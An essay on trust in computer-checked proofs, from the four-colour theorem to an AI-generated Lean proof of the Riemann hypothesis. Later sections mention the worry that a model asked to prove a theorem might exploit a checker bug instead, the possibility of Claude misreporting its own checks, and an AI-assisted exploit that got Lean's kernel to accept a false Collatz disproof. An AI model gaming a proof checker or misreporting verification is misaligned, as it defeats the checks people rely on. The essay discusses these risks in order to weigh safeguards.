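Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. The proof depended on about 1,200 hours of computing, and no person could check all of it by hand. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether mathematicians know the theorem by reason or only by trusting a machine.

According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries that share a border have different colours. Each country must be in one piece, and touching only at a point doesn't count as sharing a border.

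### What the program checked

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries, and four colours would be enough for every smaller map. They looked for a list of configurations (groups of adjoining countries) that was unavoidable, meaning that every map of the relevant kind contains at least one of them. Each configuration also had to be reducible, meaning roughly that if the rest of a map can be coloured with four colours, the whole map can be too. A smallest five-colour map can't contain a reducible configuration, but it would have to contain one from the list, so no such map exists.

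A country with three neighbours is reducible because, if the map without it can be coloured with four colours, its neighbours use at most three of them, which leaves one for the missing country. Alfred Kempe, a barrister who published a supposed proof in 1879, used a list of four configurations: a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. The list was unavoidable, but his argument that a country with five neighbours is reducible was wrong, and nobody pointed this out for eleven years.

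Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, shows how the method works for a group of four five-sided countries inside a ring of six others. Ignoring which colour is which, there are 31 ways to colour the ring. In 16 of them, the four inner countries can be coloured without changing the ring. The other 15 need a technique of Kempe's, which takes a connected patch of countries in two colours, say red and blue, with no other red or blue neighbours, and swaps the two colours throughout the patch. The colouring still obeys the rules, but the ring may now have a different pattern. A proof of reducibility has to allow for every way such patches might join up outside the ring. Here, swaps can turn all 15 patterns into ones that work, so the configuration is reducible.

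Appel and Haken's program, written with the graduate student John Koch, tested much larger configurations. The number of ring patterns roughly triples with each extra country and reaches 199,291 for a ring of 14, the largest they needed. They estimated that checking the computer's output for one of the harder configurations would take a person five years of 40-hour weeks.

According to Wilson, Appel and Haken's preprint listed 1,936 configurations, which they cut to 1,482 for publication and later to 1,405. Other accounts, including Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof* (2026), give 1,834. For each configuration, the hard part was proving that no smallest map needing five colours could contain it, whatever the rest of the map looked like. Some philosophers describe the program as colouring 1,834 graphs, but colouring a configuration is easy.

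Appel and Haken showed by hand that their list was unavoidable, using discharging, a method invented by the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch. Each country with k neighbours starts with a charge of 6 − k. If exactly three countries meet at every corner, the charges on the whole map add up to 12. Moving charge between countries by fixed rules doesn't change the total, so at least one country must end up with a positive charge. A list of all the surroundings in which that can happen is therefore unavoidable.

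For example, suppose every country has at least five neighbours, and each five-sided country gives a fifth of a unit to every neighbour with seven or more sides. A positive charge can then remain only near a five-sided country that borders another five-sided country or a six-sided one, so every such map must contain one of these two pairs. Neither pair is known to be reducible, so Appel and Haken needed 487 rules and went through about 10,000 cases.

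Appel and Haken thought that someone could check the discharging by hand in a couple of months, but that checking the reductions by hand was virtually impossible. The journal's referees worked through the discharging from the full notes and checked the reductions with an independent program.

When Haken lectured on the proof in Toronto that summer, many mathematicians were uneasy and suspected an error somewhere in the printouts. But the errors people found were mostly in the part done by hand. Before the announcement, Appel's daughter Laurel had spent a month checking 700 pages of that part and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typos. Later a student, Ulrich Schmidt, found a mistake that took Haken two weeks to fix. Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that he knew of no more thorough attempt to verify the proof than Schmidt's, which covered about 40% of the discharging part.

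### Tymoczko's argument

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the proof had changed what kind of knowledge mathematics could be. Nobody has gone through the reductions, so mathematicians believe they succeeded because of a computer's output. That output is a good reason only if carefully written programs are reliable. People learn this from experience, much as they learn which thermometers to trust. Knowledge of the theorem therefore depends partly on experience, which makes it empirical.

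In a passage quoted in *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, Tymoczko writes that mathematicians can know the theorem "only a posteriori", meaning only with the help of experience, and that this knowledge is subject to "the uncertainty of our instruments, computer and program". He still considers it knowledge, but he holds that anyone who accepts the theorem is committed to a new concept of proof that allows experiments in mathematics.

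Edward Swart, who had been close to a proof of his own when Appel and Haken announced theirs, replied that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them (Swart 1980). This doesn't quite answer Tymoczko's argument. Perhaps any mathematical truth could be known by reason alone, but Tymoczko was asking how people in 1979 actually knew the four-colour theorem. Swart also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem, which suggests that he too thought the method of proof mattered.

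Calling the computation an experiment also seems not quite right. Secco and Pereira (2017) connect this part of the debate with Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments. If someone reran the computation and one of the 1,482 reductions failed, mathematicians would conclude that one of the runs had gone wrong, not that configurations sometimes behave differently. But they would still have to find out which run was faulty, and that is partly a question about machines.

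Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker agreed with Tymoczko in 1980 that belief in the theorem rests on empirical evidence, but they denied that this was new. They argued that, by the same reasoning, much of traditional mathematics rests on such evidence too. Someone who accepts a long hand calculation assumes that careful people seldom make mistakes in such calculations. That assumption is also empirical, and judging by Laurel Appel's 800 corrections, it isn't obviously better supported than the one about computers.

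Tymoczko could reply that the reader of an ordinary proof sees for herself that each step follows. But if the proof takes her three months to read, by the end she is relying on her memory or her notes for nearly all the earlier steps.

### Burge and the remembered lemma

Tyler Burge addressed the question in 1998. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes his answer as an extension of his earlier work on testimony, which compared believing a speaker with relying on memory in a long proof.

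Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma on Monday and uses it on Tuesday, when she remembers proving it but no longer has the steps in mind. On Burge's view, her justification for the lemma is still Monday's proof. She doesn't need the empirical argument that such memories are nearly always accurate and that the lemma is therefore probably true. Burge calls memory's role here "purely preservative" (quoted in Malmgren, *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*), meaning that it keeps a belief available without adding to its justification.

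If relying on memory always required a premise about memory, people could know a theorem a priori only if its proof were short enough to take in at once. Detlefsen and Luker might have accepted that conclusion. Anyone who thinks ordinary long proofs give a priori knowledge has to reject Tymoczko's argument or explain why it applies only to computers.

Burge thinks that Appel and Haken could rely on their program in much the same way. They knew how to test a configuration, and the program ran that test thousands of times. Their justification for the theorem is the reasoning the program carried out, which includes no premise about the reliability of computers. They don't need evidence beforehand that the machine is sound, but they would lose their right to rely on its output if they learned it was faulty, just as the mathematician would if she learned she had been feverish on Monday.

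The comparison isn't perfect, because the mathematician's memory preserves a proof she went through herself on Monday, whereas nobody ever went through the reductions. Here the computer is more like a colleague who says he has finished his share of a calculation. So Burge needs his views of both memory and testimony, and a reader who found his view of testimony too trusting will probably think the same of his view of computers.

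His answer also covers only programs that carry out reasoning of a kind people could do themselves. That description fits another of Appel and Haken's programs less well. They had used it since 1972 to look for good discharging methods, and by 1975 they could no longer predict what it would do. They thought its strategies were often cleverer than anything they would have tried. But they later abandoned the program and did the final discharging by hand, so the proof doesn't depend on it. The reductions came from a routine test that they understood.

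### Known errors

Computers make mistakes, and so do the people who program them. In September 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who ran the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the four-colour theorem would follow if one particular configuration was reducible in a certain way. Heesch recognised it from his list of configurations that had this property. Shimamoto asked for another check anyway. After 26 hours, the computer showed that the configuration did not have the property.

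An entitlement like Burge's can hold even when the source is known to make mistakes. People know that they sometimes misremember, and they go on relying on memory unless they have a particular reason for doubt. But an entitlement to believe a result doesn't determine how confident to be in it, and when a proof has many parts, even a small error rate can make a mistake somewhere likely. If each of the 1,482 reports had an independent chance of one in 1,000 of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 23%. If the chance of error was one in a million, it would be about 99.9%. To judge which figure is closer to the truth, a mathematician has to find out about computers and programmers, as Tymoczko said.

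She also has to know what kind of error to expect. Rerunning a program can expose a random hardware fault, but a mistake in the program will give the same wrong answer every time, so the referees' independent program was a better test. A single wrong report might not have mattered much, because Appel and Haken could usually replace a bad configuration with others. Haken was impressed by how easily they had repaired the mistakes Laurel found, and spoke of the proof's "incredible stability".

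Before writing *A New Proof of the Four-Colour Theorem* (1996), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues tried to read Appel and Haken's proof and soon gave up. They were bothered less by its use of a computer than by the complicated part that readers were supposed to check by hand. Their own proof has only 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and a computer can check both parts in a few hours. They tested the reductions with two independent programs and compared some of the intermediate numbers.

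In their 1997 paper on the theorem, Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas admit that they haven't proved that their compiler or hardware works correctly, and that these "have to be taken on faith". But they think a computer is far less likely to make the same error on every machine and every run than a person is to make a mistake in the same amount of casework. This seems right, and it is an empirical judgment. So people can agree with Tymoczko that their confidence rests partly on empirical evidence and still be more confident in the computer than in a mathematician.

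### Whether the user must understand the program

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding* explains that Burge's entitlements don't require a person to be able to give reasons for her beliefs. This suggests that a student who knows nothing about reducibility could be entitled to rely on Appel and Haken's program. Some philosophers who defend Burge's answer also require the program to be transparent, so that its users could in principle say which configuration it is testing and how.

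If someone replaced the program with one that prints "reducible" for every input, the student couldn't tell the difference, though Haken would notice as soon as he looked at the code. If she was entitled to believe the real program's output, she may be equally entitled to believe the replacement's. She is like the patient whose doctor only pretends to be thorough.

The student could protect herself without learning to read the code. If she knows where Kempe went wrong, she can test the program on a single five-sided country, which the standard methods can't reduce. The fake program would report it as reducible. A cleverer fake might contain a list of such cases, so passing this test wouldn't prove much by itself, but each new test she invents makes a fake harder to write. Testing the program is therefore a good way to find out whether to trust it, as is understanding it.

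### Gonthier's formal proof

In 2000 Georges Gonthier, a computer scientist, set out to prove that part of Robertson and colleagues' program was correct. He used Coq, a general-purpose program that checks formal proofs. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, says that he succeeded but then had to ask whether he had stated the program's correctness in the right way. To settle this, he formalised the entire theorem, and he finished in 2005. He dealt with the reductions as follows:

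1. He defined in Coq's language what it means for a configuration to be reducible.
2. He wrote a program to test configurations.
3. He proved that any configuration that passes the test is reducible, and Coq checked this proof.
4. Coq ran the test on each of Robertson and colleagues' 633 configurations. For the largest ones, this can mean about 20 million cases.

If a bug had let the program pass configurations that weren't reducible, the claim in the third step would have been false, and Gonthier could not have proved it unless Coq itself was faulty. Rerunning Appel and Haken's program could not have ruled out a bug of this kind.

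Gonthier, in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem*, lists what a reader still has to trust: the processor, the operating system, Coq, and the compiler used to build Coq. All four are general-purpose, so people have many chances to notice a fault while using them for other work. He thinks they have probably been tested more than the mind of any mathematician who might review the proof.

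The formal proof is about 60,000 lines long, but a sceptic needs to read only about 200 of them, which define the real numbers and what counts as a map. She can't skip these, because if the definitions counted countries that touch only at a point as neighbours, a map shaped like a sliced pie would need as many colours as it has slices. Gonthier first proved a version of the theorem for abstract structures called hypermaps, but a reader would have had to work through 5,000 lines of definitions and combinatorics to be sure that it was about maps. He then added a version about ordinary regions of the plane to spare readers that work.

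Tymoczko's premise remains, but it is narrower and better supported. A reader now has to believe only that Coq and the machine running it worked, rather than that careful programmers usually get things right. Gonthier says the validity of such a checker "can be ascertained empirically", because it runs on many inputs. Detlefsen and Luker's comparison of computers with people now favours computers even more, since Coq also checked the arguments that people had previously verified by hand.

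The change mostly helps Burge's position. Coq applies explicit rules of logic, and a person could follow any single step, so it is easier to describe Coq as carrying out human reasoning than to describe Appel and Haken's machine code that way. Coq can also write out the logical steps for another program to check, but this record leaves out the calculations, so the second program would have to repeat them.

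A reader who trusts Coq and has read the 200 lines no longer has to understand the program that tests the configurations, because Coq has checked a proof that it works. She doesn't have to know how Gonthier found that proof either. He says that many of his proofs look more like scripts for testing software than like mathematical arguments, but she can ignore this.

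## A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody has read

Gonthier knew how his proof of the four-colour theorem worked, even though Coq checked it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of code, far too long for anyone to read, and no paper came with it. It was written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant whose small core program, the kernel, checks formal proofs, and it built on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

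The zeta function is the sum 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the complex number s has a real part greater than 1, and mathematicians extend it in a standard way to every other complex number except 1. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the function equals zero only when s is a negative even integer or has a real part of ½.

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge's code also proves a more general version, about a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

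Alpöge first said that there was no paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge later admitted this figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages, most of which he thought would turn out to be unnecessary.

### Four questions about a Lean proof

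Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained how to judge such a proof in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog Xena. He gave four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code that an AI model has written:

1. Does the formal statement match the claim in ordinary words?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
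4. Does the proof rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

People have to answer the first question themselves, because a checker has no access to what they meant to claim. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, since 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had already answered the question. Mathlib contained a formal statement, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.

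In ordinary words, Mathlib's version is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor equal to −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. It uses n + 1 because n can be 0. It excludes 1 because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and the usual zeta function has none at 1. This statement was written before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to suit the proof.

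When Lean compiles a file, it fills in the details that the code leaves out, and the kernel checks the result. Until someone else has compiled the code, the public has only the author's word that it works. Anthropic had asked Buzzard that autumn to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, so it gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

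Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, so even a suspicious person didn't have to rely on a check run on a machine the prover had supplied. On the day of the release, Sutherland (2026) reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files had compiled without an error.

Code that compiles can still prove something other than the intended statement. One of those files might have changed the meaning of a symbol, or added the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, which would make the proof one line long. To rule this out, members of the Lean community used Comparator, which *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes as a judge for Lean proofs. The verifier writes a "challenge" file that contains the statement, with "sorry" in place of the proof. Comparator then tests whether the prover's code proves exactly that statement.

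The challenge file for the Riemann hypothesis used only Mathlib, so nothing in Alpöge's code could affect what it meant. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed the match. Sutherland also found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms and that his copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one.

The remaining risk is a bug in the kernel, which is itself a program. Lean's developers had found some kernel bugs that summer, so they and other volunteers ran the proof through several more checkers, written in different programming languages. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes. Another, lean4lean, stopped before finishing five of the files because they needed very long calculations that exceeded its step limit, and accepted them when Sutherland raised the limit.

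Lean code can also run other programs while it compiles, so malicious code could in principle interfere with the checking. The additional checkers mostly worked from an export, a 62-gigabyte file that lists definitions and proof steps and contains no code to run. Even if malicious code had produced the export, a series of valid steps that ends in the right statement would still be a proof.

None of the four questions is about how Claude found the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude through repeated attempts. If Claude had found the same argument by luck in an afternoon, every check would have given the same result.

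Facts about the prover did matter before the checks. Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Terence Tao had said on a podcast in October that AI still couldn't touch the Riemann hypothesis, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Anyone who agreed with him had good reason to doubt Alpöge's announcement on Friday morning, but after the checks, by Saturday afternoon, his view gave them little reason to doubt it.

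### A checker with its own proof

Two of these programs, called con-leche and con-ron, have been through a check of their own. A formal proof, which assumes the axioms of set theory, shows that neither will ever accept a false proof. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he wanted such a checker because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in checkers, and because some people wondered whether a model told to prove a theorem might look for a bug to exploit instead. He says he has seen this only when someone asked the model to do it.

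*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) summarises the proof as showing that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, all of them can be read as being about sets, and every theorem is true on that reading. No contradiction can be true of sets, so if con-leche ever accepted a proof of one, set theory itself would be contradictory, which would undermine most of mathematics as well as Lean.

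This set theory is slightly stronger than the usual one. Con-leche's proof follows earlier work by Mario Carneiro. *Lean4Lean* recounts that Carneiro showed Lean's logic is consistent if the standard axioms are consistent with the existence of certain enormous infinite sets, called inaccessible cardinals. The standard axioms can't prove that these sets exist, but few mathematicians expect them to cause a contradiction.

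A valid Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that the hypothesis is true, provided that Lean's logic is consistent. Consistency isn't enough for every statement, because a consistent system can still prove some false ones. But if the Riemann hypothesis were false, the zeta function would have a zero that the hypothesis rules out, and a long enough calculation could prove that the zero was there. Lean could check that calculation, so there would be valid Lean proofs of both the hypothesis and its negation, and Lean's logic would be inconsistent.

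The proof about con-leche covers its source code, but de Moura points out that the compiler that turns this code into a running program might have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. De Moura thinks the two languages' compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

There is also some circularity, because Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche works. Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof, under Breitner's close supervision. An Anthropic model thus helped produce the theorem, a program for checking it, and the proof that the program works.

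Claude's involvement, which would look like a conflict of interest in a human institution, would matter only if a flaw in the official kernel had let through a false proof about con-leche, and con-leche then had a flaw that made it wrongly accept the Riemann proof. The official kernel and nanoda, both older than con-leche, would also have to be wrong about the Riemann proof. A verifier who ignored con-leche would still have strong evidence from the other two.

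It is hard to say how strong the evidence is when a proof passes the checkers. A theorem limits how often a composite number can pass the Miller–Rabin test, but no theorem gives a false-acceptance rate for real proof checkers on real computers. Someone who thinks that one in 1,000 claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis is right would need a false-acceptance rate of about one in a million to be 99.9% confident in one that passes. Two checkers that each accept one false proof in 1,000 would be enough if their mistakes were independent.

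Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, writes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers were wrong. This is reassuring to the extent that the checkers would make different mistakes. They are written in different languages, so they are unlikely to share a coding error, but they all apply the same logic. If that logic had a flaw, a tenth checker would not catch it. The proof about con-leche is valuable mainly because it addresses this possibility.

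### What people have learned since

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he repeated the main checks on computers at the University of Waterloo, and that the checks finished on 21 November with no errors. He has also been trying to work out how the proof works.

With help from Claude and two other AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a certain sum over powers of primes, and two other estimates. The guide proves the two estimates using theorems from the literature, but it only reduces the main inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The guide alone therefore doesn't prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a reader would still need the Lean code for the central step.

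Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last. On a very early look, the proof seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands program, a set of conjectures and theorems that links number theory to other fields. Tao expected digestion to take some time, but noted that mathematicians could at least ask Alpöge for help.

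According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers found that the final argument used only 6.6% of the code. Much of the rest was groundwork, developing established mathematics that Mathlib didn't yet contain. The volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting all the code the theorems didn't depend on, but this removed only about 8% of it, and the shorter version never compiled.

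On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, released *grh-lean*, a complete rewrite he made with colleagues and Claude. One edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and another has about 300,000 and includes explanations for human readers. The theorems are the same as in the original, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted the shorter edition. Jay says that an ordinary 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory can build it in one or two hours.

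The rewrite probably added little to the confidence of people who had already run the original. Its main benefit was to let many more people run the check themselves, and to bring the argument closer to a manageable length for those who want to understand it.

### An opaque prover and a transparent checker

The year before, the philosophers Eamon Duede and Kevin Davey considered almost exactly this situation when they asked whether a person can know a mathematical fact a priori just because a computer has reported it. They agreed with Burge, against Tymoczko, that Appel and Haken could know the four-colour theorem in this way, because their program carried out human reasoning on their behalf.

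This argument depends on the program being transparent. For Duede and Davey, this means that people must know and understand the procedure the program follows and be able to see how its code carries out that procedure, although nobody has to watch every step.

Neural networks fail this test. Duede and Davey imagine a mathematician who trains a network to recognise graphs that need at most four colours. It makes no mistakes on her test graphs. She then runs it on a set of graphs that, in their simplified account of Appel and Haken's proof, is enough to settle the four colour theorem, and it classifies them all as needing at most four colours. This gives her good inductive evidence, like a reading from a reliable thermometer. But she can't say how the network classified any particular graph, so she can't treat its work as her own reasoning carried out by a machine.

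If the network instead reported that one graph needed five colours, she could check that graph by hand. If the report was right, she would know a priori that the theorem was false, but she would know it from her own check. Duede and Davey give a real example of the same kind, which concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of n numbers, where each number is 0, 1 or 2. No three different lists in the collection add up, entry by entry, to multiples of 3. Researchers used a language model to write programs that construct cap sets, scored the results automatically, and fed the better programs back to the model. They eventually found a cap set with 512 members for n = 8, beating the previous record of 496. Nobody could follow how the model came up with the program, but people could check the 512 lists.

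The hardest case is a proof that is too long for people to check. Duede and Davey's argument goes like this:

1. An opaque model stores a huge proof on a hard drive, set out as a series of explicit logical steps.
2. People write a transparent checker, which tests that the proof starts from genuine axioms and that every step follows an accepted rule.
3. The checker finds no errors. Since it does what a human checker would do, its users know a priori that a correct proof exists.
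4. If a correct proof of a claim exists, the claim is true. So they know the claim a priori as well.

Nobody needs to understand how the model found the proof. But a model's claim to have a proof it can't produce is still inductive evidence.

Their conclusion closely matches what Buzzard's four questions assume, though they ask for a checker that works "in exactly the way a human would". Lean's kernel sometimes settles a step by a long calculation that no person would choose to do. But a person could in principle follow any part of it, which is all Burge's argument seems to need. Con-leche is a more interesting case because Claude wrote it. That doesn't make con-leche opaque, since an opaque process can produce readable code. And someone who accepts the proof that con-leche works has less need to read its code, just as Gonthier's readers didn't have to study his program for testing configurations.

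A priori knowledge doesn't necessarily deserve more confidence than inductive evidence. If a model's announcements of theorems had been right 9,999 times out of 10,000, its announcement of a similar theorem, even without a proof, would be a better reason for belief than many published proofs. The difficulty is in deciding which theorems are similar enough. A model might have an excellent record on problems that took experts a week and still be wrong about one that had been unsolved since 1859. A checker applies the same rules to easy and hard proofs, so its record on easy proofs is a much better guide to its reliability on hard ones.

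### Someone who has only read the announcement

Duede and Davey describe people who run the checker themselves, but most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis have not done so. Suppose Nadia, a school mathematics teacher, read the Lean and Mathlib communities' announcement on 21 November and believed it. It isn't obvious that she knows the theorem a priori, even if Duede and Davey are right about the people who ran the checks.

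One could try to extend their argument with Burge's view of testimony. If Nadia may accept what an apparently rational source tells her, just as she may rely on her own memory, then someone who knows the theorem a priori might pass that justification on by telling her it is true.

But Burge's default applies only when the hearer has no stronger reason for doubt, and Nadia has one. People claim to prove the Riemann hypothesis every year, and they are nearly always wrong, so she needs evidence that this claim is different. The announcement gives her some: dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed the statement, and several checkers accepted the export. These events took place on particular computers, and Nadia learned about them from other people, whose honesty and competence she is relying on. Her justification is therefore partly empirical, even if that of the people who ran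 the checks is not.

Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool in which Claude carries out tasks on the user's computer. So Claude helped to check a proof that it had helped to write. Anyone who suspected Claude of deliberately deceiving people about it shouldn't be satisfied with Claude's report that a checker had accepted the proof.

Sutherland published the exported proof, the logs and the commands for repeating the checks, along with digital fingerprints that reveal any change to the files. The fastest check takes less than four minutes on a large machine, and other people could run it without Claude. It would take only one of them to expose a false report, and that person would have become famous.

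How confident Nadia should be depends on the same chain of reports. A lone reporter's mistakes can account for most of the remaining risk, but when dozens of people on different computers report the same result, their individual mistakes hardly matter, leaving only the risk of a mistake they all share, for example in the logic or the formal statement. Nadia can therefore be almost as confident as Sutherland, even though her justification is of a different kind.

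Since 25 November she has also been able to check the shorter proof at home. She would still have to trust the people who built her computer and wrote the checkers, but she would no longer have to rely on someone else's report that the proof had passed.

### Proofs that people can understand and share

In September, after OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguished two notions of proof in *After Math*. A logical proof is a series of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas they can grasp, explain to each other and use elsewhere. For most of history the two went together, because nobody could have produced an enormously complicated logical proof without understanding why the theorem was true.

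This used to mean that if someone had a valid proof of a hard theorem, a colleague could be fairly sure that the author understood it and could answer questions about it. Readers of Alpöge's code can't infer this, although they can be at least as sure that the steps are valid.

Silvia De Toffoli and Duede returned to the subject in December with *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs should be intelligible and shareable, and that proofs have needed both qualities to justify mathematical beliefs. They also say that mathematicians value proof so highly because it offers "non-testimonial reasons" for belief. Mathematicians constantly rely on each other's work outside their own fields, but in principle anyone can check a proof without having to trust another person.

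The part about confidence seems weaker. In September the same two philosophers wrote that a Lean formalisation "secures certainty". If so, people don't need to understand a proof to be confident in its conclusion. In December the philosophers added that formal proofs are "no panacea for error", which is true, but it is also true of intelligible proofs. They admit that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes.

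The point about testimony doesn't clearly favour intelligible proofs either. Suppose Alpöge had published a beautifully written 1,000-page paper that used the Langlands program. Perhaps a few dozen people could have checked it, after months of work, and everyone else would have had to take their word. With Lean, a student who has never heard of the Langlands program can run the checker on her own computer. She has to trust the software, but she needs to trust far fewer people's judgment about this theorem.

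Torres reports that on the day Alpöge's proof appeared, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI and also claimed to prove the generalised hypothesis. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Experts could read Masullo's draft and discuss its ideas with him, but it still deserved much less confidence than the 17 million lines of code that nobody had read.

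De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case when they write about understanding. They compare an unexplained answer to the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where a computer gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything. Mathematicians want to know what makes a theorem true, partly because the ideas in one proof help with the next. The Riemann code may contain such ideas, but knowing that a checker accepted the code doesn't tell us what they are.

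Duede's two papers are compatible if we separate these questions. He and Davey argue that people can know a theorem from a proof that no human could survey. He and De Toffoli argue that such a proof doesn't give mathematicians everything they want from a solution. Someone could accept both claims, and also decline to call Alpöge's code a proof, without becoming less confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

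Many mathematicians seem to take roughly this position. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the result and then said they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres quotes, expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available. He also thought mathematicians would not be satisfied with 17 million lines of code, and that extracting the ideas would take years.

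Others put reliability first. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilisation. Hales led the project to formalise his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. The project took about 20 years of human labour. An engineer can rely on a theorem without knowing why it is true, but a number theorist who hopes to prove the next conjecture usually needs to know why.

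Understanding can also make a small difference to confidence. If mathematicians eventually prove Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses in classical terms, they will have a reason to believe the theorem that doesn't depend on Lean. The work would probably also expose any mistake that every checker had missed. So even someone who cares only about whether the theorem is true has a good reason to want a readable proof, although the checks have left very little doubt.

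## A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted

On 25 July 2026, four months before Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in Lean. Kumar is a computer scientist who had helped to build a different proof checker. Lean's official kernel accepted the proof, and so did Nanoda, the main alternative. The proof exploited a flaw in each checker and had no bearing on the conjecture.

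The Collatz conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that repeating a simple rule eventually turns any positive whole number into 1. If the number is even, the rule halves it, and if it is odd, the rule multiplies it by three and adds one. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Starting from 27, the sequence takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232 on the way.

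A disproof would have been a sensation, but the claim wasn't absurd. Lawrence Paulson, who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, discusses the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. He notes that extensive testing had never found a counterexample, but that AI models had become quite good at finding counterexamples to other conjectures. If some starting number led into a loop that missed 1, anyone could confirm it with arithmetic, much as Cole's audience could confirm his factors, but a proof that exploits a flaw in the checker doesn't need to produce such a number.

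### From the announcement to the fix

Lean's developers had fixed a different kernel flaw three days earlier. Patrick Hulin had found it with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could exploit that flaw only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it could already cheat in cruder ways. People who checked proofs from possibly dishonest sources with the recommended method, which uses Comparator, were safe.

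Comparator also accepted Kumar's proof. Lean's chief architect explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that Kumar produced the proof with AI assistance. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a statement that can never be true, and reported the problem. The developers had a fix ready one hour later. Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and a corrected version of Lean came out the same day.

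Roughly, the kernel skipped a check on one part of a complicated kind of definition. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that a malicious program could use this flaw to get any theorem accepted. Kumar could also have used it to get the kernel to accept a proof that the Collatz conjecture is true.

Reviewers who looked closely could tell that the proof was a cheat, and so could Claude. The definition the proof relies on gives an error when written as ordinary Lean code, because an earlier stage of Lean makes the check that the kernel skipped. Lean's tool for viewing definitions also gives an error on it. An honest author was therefore very unlikely to trigger the flaw.

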